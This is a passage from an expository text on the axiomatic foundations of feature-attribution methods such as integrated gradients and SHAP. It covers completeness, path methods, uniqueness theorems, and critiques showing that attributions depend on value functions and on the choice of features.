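Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

F(x) − F(x′) = h(1) − h(0) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ

Sensitivity(a) also follows. A feature that doesn't change gets zero because its attribution is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so if only one feature changes, it gets the entire difference in output.

Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough to prove completeness. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give a score of zero for a rise of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions where there is a limit to how fast the output can change, which holds for common networks, and where the slopes exist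 at almost every point of the path.

The second condition can fail in practice. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where x₁ = x₂, which is true at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined along that line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if the line mostly avoids such points, replacing every ReLU with a smooth approximation gives scores that converge to those of the original network. The same problem arises with cost functions in economics, and *Cost sharing* extends the underlying rule to functions that are convex or piecewise linear.

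Completeness lets people read the scores as amounts contributed to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms got identical scores even though their neighbours differed. The cause was a flaw in the network's design, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

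### Computing the scores

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

For the loan applicant, one step uses only the slopes at her own values and gives the earlier total of 39, which is six points too high. Twenty steps give 17.15, 21.15 and −5, which total 33.3, within 1% of the correct 33.

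Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%. For a translation network, whose output is highly non-linear, they used 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the difference between the two outputs and adding steps if they don't. This check takes little computation, but it can't detect errors in individual scores that cancel in the total.

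### From axioms to paths

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients isn't the only method with both Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance. To narrow the choice, they keep implementation invariance and completeness and add two axioms, the **dummy axiom** from cost sharing, which they call Sensitivity(b), and **linearity**. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, if a bank averages the outputs of two models, the attribution for the average should be the average of the two attributions.

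Linearity is the least obvious of these axioms, but together with the dummy axiom it explains why a method should use slopes. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) give a short proof in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Suppose two models F and G have the same slope for income everywhere. Then F − G doesn't depend on income, so the dummy axiom gives income a score of zero for F − G. By linearity, income's scores for F and G are equal. So for a given input and baseline, a feature's score can depend on the model only through that feature's slopes. The marginality condition in Young's theorem is the equivalent restriction for coalitions.

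This still doesn't fix which slopes to use. A **path method** picks some route γ from the baseline to the input, straight or not, and adds up the slopes along it:

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γ′ᵢ(α) dα

where γ′ᵢ(α) is how fast feature i is moving at that point of the route. The loan applicant's scores depend on the route:

| Route from baseline to applicant | Income | Years | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
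| income first, then years, then debt | 14 | 24 | −5 |
| years first, then income, then debt | 20 | 18 | −5 |
| average of these two | 17 | 21 | −5 |
| straight line | 17 | 21 | −5 |

Each row adds up to 33, and all four methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods always satisfy these three axioms and completeness, and they cited a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman as proof.

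Friedman's theorem allows more methods than the wording of Sundararajan and colleagues suggests. In *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, Friedman showed that any additive cost-sharing rule satisfying the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many. Friedman (2004) later gave a direct proof in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*. The Shapley value is one such average. With the single-reference rule, each order in which SHAP adds features is a path that switches one feature at a time from baseline to input. We therefore can't use these axioms to choose between SHAP and integrated gradients, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averages over several paths would also satisfy their axioms.

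The case for a single path is mostly practical. The pixels of a 10,000-pixel image can be switched from baseline to input in 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Some of the partly switched images may also look unlike anything in the training data. These are good reasons to prefer integrated gradients on images, but they matter much less for a loan model with three columns.

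### A gap between costs and models

Friedman's theorem is about cost functions, in a setting where serving more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neither condition holds for models, whose outputs can fall as a feature rises and whose attributions often contain negative scores.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that, because of this difference, the claim about path methods is false if the paths must be monotone, meaning that no feature ever reverses direction. Their counterexample is F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ back to 0. The output stays at 0 during the first step, rises to 1 during the second and falls back to 0 during the third, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores −1. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could produce a negative score here,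 since neither slope of F is negative in this range.

Such detours also disprove a smaller claim in the original paper, that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). For F = x₁x₂ − x₁ and the same route, the output falls from 0 to −1, and only x₁ differs between the endpoints. By linearity, x₁ gets 1 − 1 = 0 and x₂ gets −1. The scores sum to the change in output, but they assign all of it to x₂, which is the same at both endpoints. Completeness does imply Sensitivity(a) for monotone paths, as Lundstrom and colleagues confirm.

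The axiom of **non-decreasing positivity** closes the gap. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values toward their input values. A method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The proof works by adding a linear function to the model, steep enough that the sum never decreases, then applying Friedman's theorem to the sum and subtracting the linear part. This works for smooth models, and the result extends to ReLU networks where the paths mostly avoid the creases.

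The new axiom seems easy to accept. If more income and more years in a job can only raise an applicant's score, it would be strange to report that her extra income lowered it. When Lundstrom and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether methods that don't use paths can satisfy the original four axioms.

### From paths to the straight line

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one fixed path, the path integral above is the only formula for the scores that satisfies completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom. The proof also assumes that a feature's score depends only on that feature's contributions along the path, and not on how fast we travel it. These conditions don't determine which path to use.

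Sundararajan and colleagues choose a straight line because it is the simplest path and, they claim, the only one that preserves symmetry. Their symmetry axiom says that two features must get equal scores if swapping them doesn't change the function and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

The function x₁x₂ shows why symmetry constrains the path. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. A straight line gives each feature half, while the curve x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. Some other curves also split the square in half, but the proof rules them out with a different symmetric function, which changes only on a stretch of the path where one feature is larger than the other.

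However, the axiom applies only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas prove that the two features must then move together, and point out that otherwise nothing forces the path to be straight. The loan applicant's income goes from 40 to 60 and her years from 2 to 5, so the axiom does not constrain her path. A method could move features together when they share both their starting and final values, and one after another otherwise. It would preserve symmetry in the original sense, yet it could attribute 14 to her income and 24 to her years.

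Lerma and Lucas give a different counterexample, a line with a bend that disappears when the features have equal values at each end. Contrary to their claim, a feature can reverse direction along this path. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), for example, x₁ falls below zero before it rises. A gentler bend fixes this, so their conclusion stands. Methods in actual use also preserve symmetry without a straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives symmetric features equal scores along a path that depends on the model. Linearity can fail with such a path, because the path for a sum of two models may differ from the path for either.

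Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried strengthening the symmetry axiom but found that this wasn't enough, so they added **affine scale invariance**, which requires scores to stay the same when we change a feature's units and adjust the model to match. For example, measuring temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit should not change its score.

This turns out to be exactly what the symmetry argument needed. We can measure the applicant's income in units that put the baseline at 0 and her own value at 1, and do the same for years and debt. Now all three features start at 0 and end at 1. Symmetry forces them to move together, which means in a straight line, and the line stays straight when we convert back to the original units. (On a monotone path, a feature that is equal in both inputs never moves, so it gets zero.)

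A straight line is therefore well justified if the method must use a single monotone path. But the Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, so the restriction to one path is what excludes it.

### Four ways to single out the method

The result about straight lines is one of four characterizations that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The other three don't assume a path.

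| Assumption that sets the method apart | Other assumptions |
|---|---|
| single monotone path | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| proportionality | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance |
| symmetric monotonicity | linearity, completeness, dummy axiom (and non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) |
| a rule for dividing products | continuity |

The last result covers only smooth models, while the first three extend to ReLU networks wherever integrated gradients has an answer.

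**Proportionality** requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the model's output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose an applicant has savings of $1 in one account and $3 in another, and a model cubes the total to get 64. Integrated gradients gives the accounts scores of 16 and 48. The Shapley values are 19 and 45, so a dollar in the smaller account gets a higher score than a dollar in the larger one, although the model treats them alike.

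Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, where adding up features often makes no sense. But affine scale invariance lets us change the features' units without changing their attributions, and this can turn any weighted sum into a plain sum. The axiom then applies to every model that puts a weighted sum through a curve, including logistic regression, one of the most common models in statistics. People already read such models by comparing the terms of the sum, and integrated gradients keeps the proportions between those terms.

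**Symmetric monotonicity** is closer to the consistency axiom behind SHAP. It compares scores per unit of change, or a feature's score divided by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A feature that hasn't changed gets zero. If the slope for feature i in one model never exceeds the slope for feature j in another, anywhere between the baseline and the input, then i's score per unit must not exceed j's. The two models can be the same, and so can the two features. In the savings example, the slopes for the two accounts are always equal, so the axiom requires equal scores per unit. Integrated gradients gives both accounts 16 per unit, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 15.

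This axiom is about slopes, so a reader can accept it without thinking of the two accounts as people with a claim to equal treatment.

The fourth characterization starts from how a method divides credit for a product. Suppose a model outputs x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit and x₂ 1/101, because x₁ supplies 100 of the 101 factors. The Shapley value gives each feature half. The theorem makes dividing credit in proportion to the number of factors an axiom. It also requires continuity, meaning that as sums of products approximate a model more closely, their scores must approach the model's scores. Only integrated gradients satisfies both conditions.

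Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but it has some justification, since setting either feature to zero would make the whole product zero. This characterization also assumes much of what it proves, because its main axiom states the answer that integrated gradients gives for products. Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity are better grounds for the method, since someone could accept them before knowing which method they lead to.

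Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best. No cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property, and they suspect the same is true of attributions. They think the less common axioms show when integrated gradients is preferable. Researchers still use the basic list of axioms to vet new methods. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts integrated gradients to causal relations between features, checks each axiom in turn, and its method satisfies all but one.

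### The smaller of two numbers

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the two methods disagree. The function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3).

Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller number, so the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients gives them 1 and 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0 and changing both raises it to 1.

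If x₁ counts left gloves and x₂ counts right gloves, the function counts pairs. With one left glove and three right ones, there is a reason to credit the left glove, because only another left glove would make a second pair. There is also a reason to credit both kinds, since there would be no pair without any right gloves. The two methods share completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom, implementation invariance and symmetry, so these axioms don't favor either result. Symmetry doesn't require equal credit here because the two features have different values in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

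One drawback of integrated gradients in this example is that its scores can jump. The whole point goes to x₁ at (1, 1.01) but to x₂ at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley values barely change. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in models with ReLU or max functions, a small change in the input can change the scores disproportionately, and that this can't happen if the model's slopes change gradually.

A feature's integrated gradients score can also fall when the feature grows. Suppose the number of left gloves rises from one to four while there are still three right gloves. The number of pairs rises from one to three, but right gloves are now the scarce ones, so the left gloves' score drops from 1 to 0. Their Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Economists rule out such drops with an axiom called demand monotonicity, under which a user who demands more never pays a smaller share. Friedman and Moulin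 (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, show that the additive rules satisfying the dummy axiom, demand monotonicity and scale invariance are exactly those based on the orders in which users join, a family that includes the Shapley value.

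## The case that axioms do not justify an explanation

A uniqueness proof shows that only one method satisfies a set of axioms, but it doesn't show that the axioms are right. Suppose we required the scores to add up to the total being explained and the first feature in the table to get all the credit. Exactly one method would satisfy both axioms, but it would be useless. Critics of the axiomatic approach mostly accept the theorems and dispute the axioms.

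Kumar et al. (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley's axioms were made for dividing a payoff, and that people want something else from an explanation. They borrow an example from Peter Lipton, in which beetles of one species grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. Lipton argued that when people explain why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't, they prefer to cite the temperature, even if they know which mutation the long-winged beetle has. His reason was that long wings always require the right temperature, while neither particular mutation is necessary.

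The Shapley value can't leave the mutation out. If we compare a beetle that has one mutation with a beetle that has neither and lives at an ordinary temperature, the temperature and the mutation get half the credit each. If the beetle has both mutations, the temperature gets two thirds and each mutation a sixth, just as the owner of the only left glove got 67 cents. That is reasonable for payments, since every contributor has a claim. An explanation can skip a contributor that the listener doesn't need to hear about. (A developer looking for faults in a model might still prefer the full division.)

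### What additivity means for a model

Kumar and colleagues mainly criticize additivity, the part of linearity that deals with sums of models. They quote Osborne and Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and the dummy axiom. Kumar and colleagues add that the sum of two games has little meaning.

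Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as one that gives every dummy feature zero and splits the total equally among the rest. The loan applicant's income, years and debt would then get 11 points each, even though her debt lowered her score. Kumar and colleagues admit that this rule is useless for linear models and that additivity seems necessary there. But they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for models that are far from additive.

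Their example is a model that multiplies several independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is zero, so only the full set of features produces a nonzero output and all the features get equal scores. With values of 1, 2 and 50, the output is 100 and each feature gets 33.3, despite the difference in size. Equal scores are partly justified here, because raising any of the three values by 1% raises the output by 1%. But the values 4, 5 and 5 would produce the same scores, so someone who sees only the scores learns only the output.

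Young's theorem replaces additivity with strong monotonicity, which rules out the equal-split rule. Under that rule, if the lender made income count for more, debt's share would rise with the total, although debt would add the same amounts as before. But Young's axioms lead to the same linear formula as Shapley's, so if the formula's linearity does harm, that counts against both sets of axioms.

### Starting from indicator functions

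Taimeskhanov and Garreau take the opposite view of linearity, which is the only usual axiom they keep. They object to completeness and the dummy axiom. If a model depends on a single feature, these two axioms fix all the scores, because that feature gets the whole change in output and the others get zero. Adding linearity extends this to smooth models, which can be written as a linear function plus a remainder. For the linear part, each feature's score must be its slope times its change. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a limit on the remainder's scores that grows with the model's curvature, so all methods that satisfy the axioms nearly agree on a nearly linear model.

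This doesn't seem like much of a flaw. Methods ought to agree on nearly linear models, and the limit still allows them to differ widely on strongly curved ones. The proof also assumes that models with nearly the same outputs get nearly the same scores, which is false for integrated gradients. The function 0.01 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) stays within 0.01 of zero, but for the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 10 and x₂ a score of −10.

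Their better argument is that a small change to one axiom can make it conflict with another. A local version of the dummy axiom, for example, would give a feature zero if the output doesn't depend on it near the input. Suppose a lender awards one point for any income above 50, and the baseline income is 40. Near an income of 60 the output is flat, so the local axiom gives income zero. But completeness requires income to get one point, the difference between the outputs at 60 and 40. Anyone who wants scores to describe how a model behaves near the input therefore has to give up completeness.

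Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose starting from models so simple that the right scores seem obvious. They use the indicator function of a rectangle, which outputs 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. With two features between 0 and 1, a point is inside the rectangle when x₁ lies in one interval and x₂ lies in another. A feature that lies in its interval gets a score equal to the length of the other feature's interval, and a feature outside its interval gets zero. They reason that if x₂'s interval is wide, x₂ would probably lie in it anyway, so x₁'s condition matters more.

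Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there. Linearity gives the scores for the sum, and as the rectangles shrink these approach

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ F(x₁, y) dy

and similarly for φ₂. Feature 1's score is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature varies over its whole range. Statisticians already plot this quantity under the name of partial dependence.

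These scores don't add up to the output, and they can credit a feature that the model ignores. If F = x₁, feature 2 gets ½ whatever its value, because ½ is the average output. Other starting scores, such as ones that subtract the overall average, avoid this. More generally, any linear method with a suitable continuity property is a weighted average of the model's outputs, possibly with negative weights, so choosing a method means choosing the weights. Single-reference Shapley values have this form, but integrated gradients fails the continuity condition, as the sine example shows. The framework is more flexible than the axioms, but the choice of weights now needs the justification that the axioms were supposed to provide. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing weights that do well on models where the right answer is known, but acknowledge that it often isn't available.

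### What linearity hides

With n features, there are 2ⁿ coalitions. Leaving out the empty coalition, the Shapley value turns the other 2ⁿ − 1 outputs into n scores. Because the rule is linear, the output patterns that give every feature a score of zero form a space with 2ⁿ − 1 − n dimensions, which is 1,023 − 10 = 1,013 for ten features. Adding any of these patterns to a model's outputs leaves every score unchanged.

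Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, use a simple set of building blocks for this space. Each block adds a fixed amount to the output of every coalition that contains exactly one member of a chosen group of two or more features. The first member of the group to join raises the output by that amount, and the second lowers it by the same amount. Each member is as likely to join first as second, so these effects cancel on average.

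Here is the loan model before and after we add 30 points to every coalition that contains either income or years but not both:

| Features present | Original output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42 | 42 |
| income | 56 | 86 |
| years | 60 | 90 |
| debt | 37 | 37 |
| income and years | 80 | 80 |
| income and debt | 51 | 81 |
| years and debt | 55 | 85 |
| all three | 75 | 75 |

In the original model, income and years reinforce each other. In the new one, either alone gives a high score, and both together give a slightly lower one. The SHAP scores are 17, 21 and −5 for both models.

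Li and colleagues show that such additions can also change which ordering of the features is best. They judge an ordering by adding the features one at a time and summing the model's outputs after each step, so an ordering does well if the output rises early. In the original loan model, the best ordering is years, income, debt, which totals 60 + 80 + 75 = 215 and matches the ordering by SHAP score. In the new model, that ordering totals 245, while years, debt, income totals 90 + 85 + 75 = 250. The best ordering now puts debt ahead of income, although debt has the only negative SHAP score.

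They prove that this can happen to any model with three or more features. The possible orderings fall into at least two groups. For any value function and any of these groups, some invisible addition moves the best ordering into that group. (They note that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on the same invisible space.) They also found, by random search, two four-player games for which the Shapley ordering is the best possible, but for the sum of the two games, the Shapley ordering is the worst possible.

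As a replacement, Li and colleagues modify the regression behind Kernel SHAP. They still fit a sum of scores to the outputs, but instead of squaring the errors they raise them to another power, such as five, which penalises the largest errors more heavily. They also drop the requirement that the scores add up. The resulting methods are not linear. On 12 data sets, with small tree models, the fifth-power version produced better orderings than all 11 linear methods on eight data sets and worse ones than the best of them on four, though some of the differences were tiny. This is decent evidence that linearity makes methods worse at finding the order in which an output rises fastest, but SHAP's inventors didn't design it for that purpose.

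### What a ranking by score means

Most people read a list of scores as a ranking, which can mislead them. In the three-feature game from the case for SHAP, the scores are 10/3, 4/3 and 10/3, so features 1 and 3 tie for first. But keeping either of them alone gives an output of 0, while keeping only feature 2, which ranks last, gives 2. Features 1 and 3 give 8 when kept together, and a ranking of single features cannot show that they depend on each other in this way.

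Some comparisons are safe, though. Take two features i and j, and write out the Shapley formula for each. After subtracting and collecting terms, we get

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither feature. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the gap between two scores is the average difference in output from having i present instead of j. If i adds at least as much as j to every such coalition, i can't score lower.

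Years and income in the loan model meet this condition. With debt absent, years gives 60 and income gives 56. With debt present, they give 55 and 51. Years is four points ahead both times, and its score is four points higher. In the three-feature game, feature 1 is two points behind feature 2 when feature 3 is absent and six points ahead when feature 3 is present. Feature 1 is two points ahead on average, but which of the two matters more depends on whether feature 3 is present.

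A list of scores doesn't show whether its ranking holds in every coalition. Income scores 22 points more than debt in both versions of the loan model. In the original, income is ahead by 19 points without years and by 25 with it. After the invisible addition, income is ahead by 49 points without years but behind by five with it. To tell these cases apart, someone has to go back to the coalition outputs, which the scores were supposed to summarise.

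### Features that fix a prediction

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues compare SHAP scores with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their actual values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one doesn't. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions for which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

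Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A tree has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, feature 2 can't change anything, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. The average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if we know only feature 1 and to 1.25 if we know only feature 2. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 when it joins first and takes away 0.25 when it joins second, for a score of zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, for a score of 0.25. (Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same. Taken literally, that would make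 1.5 the same as 1 and both features relevant, but the example works with any smaller tolerance.)

The scores satisfy all the axioms here. Feature 2 isn't a dummy, because it matters a great deal when feature 1 is 0, and the scores correctly describe how the average changes. But the common reading of a zero score as "this feature had no influence" is wrong in this case, because feature 1 alone determines the prediction.

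Their fix keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function. In one version, v(S) is 1 if holding the features in S fixed guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Adding a feature to S can never remove a guarantee, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

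One drawback of these scores is that they are NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, even for some kinds of logical circuit where ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. A faster version replaces the model with a yes-or-no function that indicates whether the output is still the same, then runs the SHAP software on that function. On six small decision trees from the same researchers' earlier work, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the faster version never did. However, these trees were already known to cause trouble, and the faster version comes with no guarantee.

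The repaired scores also give less information about amounts. In the loan model, changing any of the three features changes the output, so only the full coalition guarantees an output of exactly 75. Income, years and debt would each get a third. A wider tolerance, or a question such as whether the applicant stays above a pass mark, would produce more useful numbers, but someone has to choose the tolerance or the question.

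Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the value function, not in Shapley values. This defends the formula but weakens the argument from axioms. The original and repaired scores satisfy the same axioms, each for its own value function, so we can't use the axioms to determine which set of scores is misleading.

### Longer lists

A defender of SHAP can accept all of these examples. Ten numbers can't hold all the information in 1,023 numbers, whichever rule produces them, and the alternatives from Li and colleagues also lose most of it. If a summary has to be a plain sum, the Shapley values are the closest fit under Kernel SHAP's weights, and Li and colleagues confirm that ranking features by score gives the best order for the fitted sum. The errors come from interactions in the model, so the natural remedy is to report the interactions too.

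The blocks from Young's proof are one way to do this. The three-feature game has a block of 8 for features 1 and 3 together but none for feature 1 alone, so feature 1 is worth nothing by itself. In the loan model, the invisible addition raises the blocks for income and years from 14 and 18 to 44 and 48, and changes their joint block from 6 to −54. The large negative joint block means that income and years now substitute for each other, which the list 17, 21, −5 does not show.

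But the lists soon get long. Ten features have 45 pairs, and an image with 10,000 pixels has almost 50 million. Even for ten features, a list of 55 numbers for single features and pairs does not reflect 968 of the 1,023 dimensions. Including every larger group loses nothing, but makes the explanation as long as the table of outputs it was meant to replace.

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, keep the list short by scoring only groups that make sense to a reader. For text, these are the phrases in a sentence's grammatical structure. Each phrase gets its own amount, based on the average slope of the network's output along the straight line from the baseline when all the phrase's words change together. A phrase's score is this amount plus the amounts of all the smaller units inside it, scaled so that the whole sentence scores 1. In "Frenetic but not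 really funny", which the network classified as negative, "not really funny" scores 0.454 and "Frenetic but" scores 0.407.

This method has its own axioms, and one of them shows how easily a principle about players can be misapplied to features. It requires that no group have a negative score. Sikdar and colleagues defend it by observing that a rational player who would do harm could always do nothing instead, but the word "not" cannot choose to do nothing. They do, however, allow the sign of a phrase's effect to be reported separately. The method also needs someone to supply the groups, and here they come from English grammar, so they may not be the combinations of words that the network relies on.

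## The case for learning new features

Someone has to choose the units before SHAP or integrated gradients can score anything. The loan model's features came from the columns of a table, and the phrases scored by integrated directional gradients came from English grammar. Some researchers think this choice matters more than how a method divides the credit, and that explaining a model should start with learning which variables it computes with.

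The axioms don't help us choose between lists of features, because each one only constrains the scores within a given list. The dummy axiom is about a feature that the function ignores, symmetry is about two features with the same role, and completeness is about the total of the scores.

### One function, four lists

A function of two numbers is enough to show the problem:

F = (x₁ − x₂)²

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 4. It is 9 if only x₁ changes and 1 if only x₂ changes. SHAP with this baseline therefore gives x₁ a score of (9 + 3)/2 = 6 and x₂ a score of (1 − 5)/2 = −2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because it multiplies the average slopes, 2 and −2, by the changes in the features, 3 and 1.

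But F depends only on the difference d = x₁ − x₂. Suppose we describe each input by d and the sum s = x₁ + x₂ instead. This loses nothing, since x₁ = (s + d)/2 and x₂ = (s − d)/2. The input becomes d = 2 and s = 4, the function becomes d², and both methods give d a score of 4 and s a score of 0. We can also pair x₁ with d or with s:

| Features in the list | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 6 and −2 | 4 |
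| d and s | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| x₁ and d | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| x₁ and s | 12 and −8 | 4 |

All four lists carry the same information about the input, and each pair of scores satisfies all the axioms for its own list. Yet x₁, which equals 3 throughout, scores 6, 0 or 12, because the effect of changing x₁ depends on which other feature is held fixed. If x₂ stays fixed, the difference changes as much as x₁ does. If d stays fixed, x₂ has to move along with x₁, and the output doesn't change. If s stays fixed, x₂ has to move the opposite way, and the difference changes twice as much as x₁ does.

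Most people would probably prefer the list with d and s because it shows clearly that only the difference matters, but that preference doesn't come from any axiom. Affine scale invariance deals with new descriptions of an input, but as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines it, it covers only changes to the units or zero point of one feature, and d combines two.

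Proportionality comes closer, because it applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features. If we count x₂ as −1 instead of 1, F depends only on the sum, which here is 3 + (−1). Proportionality then requires two scores in the ratio 3 to −1 that add up to 4, which are 6 and −2 again. So even this axiom divides the credit among the terms and gives the sum no score of its own.

If we added a principle that favours lists with many zero scores, the best list would include the output itself, which here is the credit score. We can work out the loan applicant's debt from her income, years in the job and credit score, so these three describe her as fully as the original three columns. With this list, the credit score gets all 33 points and income and years get zero, which satisfies every axiom but does not explain the output.

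### Choosing the list in practice

The effect also occurs with ordinary data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained predictions about whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important feature. The researchers then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and used a median age to represent everyone in each range. Age fell to fifth place for that person, even though the classifier and the SHAP software were the same.

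In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the rank of age moved by as many as 20 places, and merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. They warn that a lender could use such steps to hide discrimination. Their example is less clean than the one with d and s, because grouping ages discards information. Still, analysts often group ages without thinking that this changes the explanation.

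Duplicated columns cause a similar problem. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no variables, two of which always have the same value. The apparent importance of one of these two, relative to the third variable, depends on whether we count its duplicate as a separate feature, even though the function is effectively the same either way.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem allows for this. They claim uniqueness only "for a given simplified input mapping", which is the function h_x that turns a list of ones and zeros into an input for the model. For F = (x₁ − x₂)², two such mappings are:

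| Units present | Input, if the units are x₁ and x₂ | Output | Input, if the units are d and s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first only | (3, 0) | 9 | (1, −1) | 4 |
| second only | (0, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| both | (3, 1) | 4 | (3, 1) | 4 |

With the symmetry axiom restored, the theorem gives exactly one set of scores for each of the two mappings, but it gives no reason to prefer either mapping. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that any mapping is possible in general, but in practice each binary value shows whether a particular input feature is present. So the features scored are usually the ones that came with the data.

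### What equivalent networks have learned

Implementation invariance also prevents the scores from showing which features a network computes internally. Suppose that network A has a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂, and a later neuron squares the result. Network B computes x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² and adds them with weights of 1, −2 and 1. Since x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² = (x₁ − x₂)², the networks agree on every input, and the axiom requires them to get the same scores. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the network has a neuron for the difference.

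The two networks have different intermediate values. In network A, the difference accounts for the entire output of 4, while in network B, three intermediate terms contribute 9, −6 and 1. A method that reported these contributions would distinguish the networks, but it would violate implementation invariance.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that the implementation invariance axiom requires attributions to "ignore all aspects of specific implementation", and that SHAP satisfies it too. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends integrated gradients to interactions, defends the axiom by arguing that scores might otherwise reflect unimportant details of a model's structure. That is a good reason if we want to know how a credit score depends on income, but not if we want to know what a network has learned, because then we are asking about its structure.

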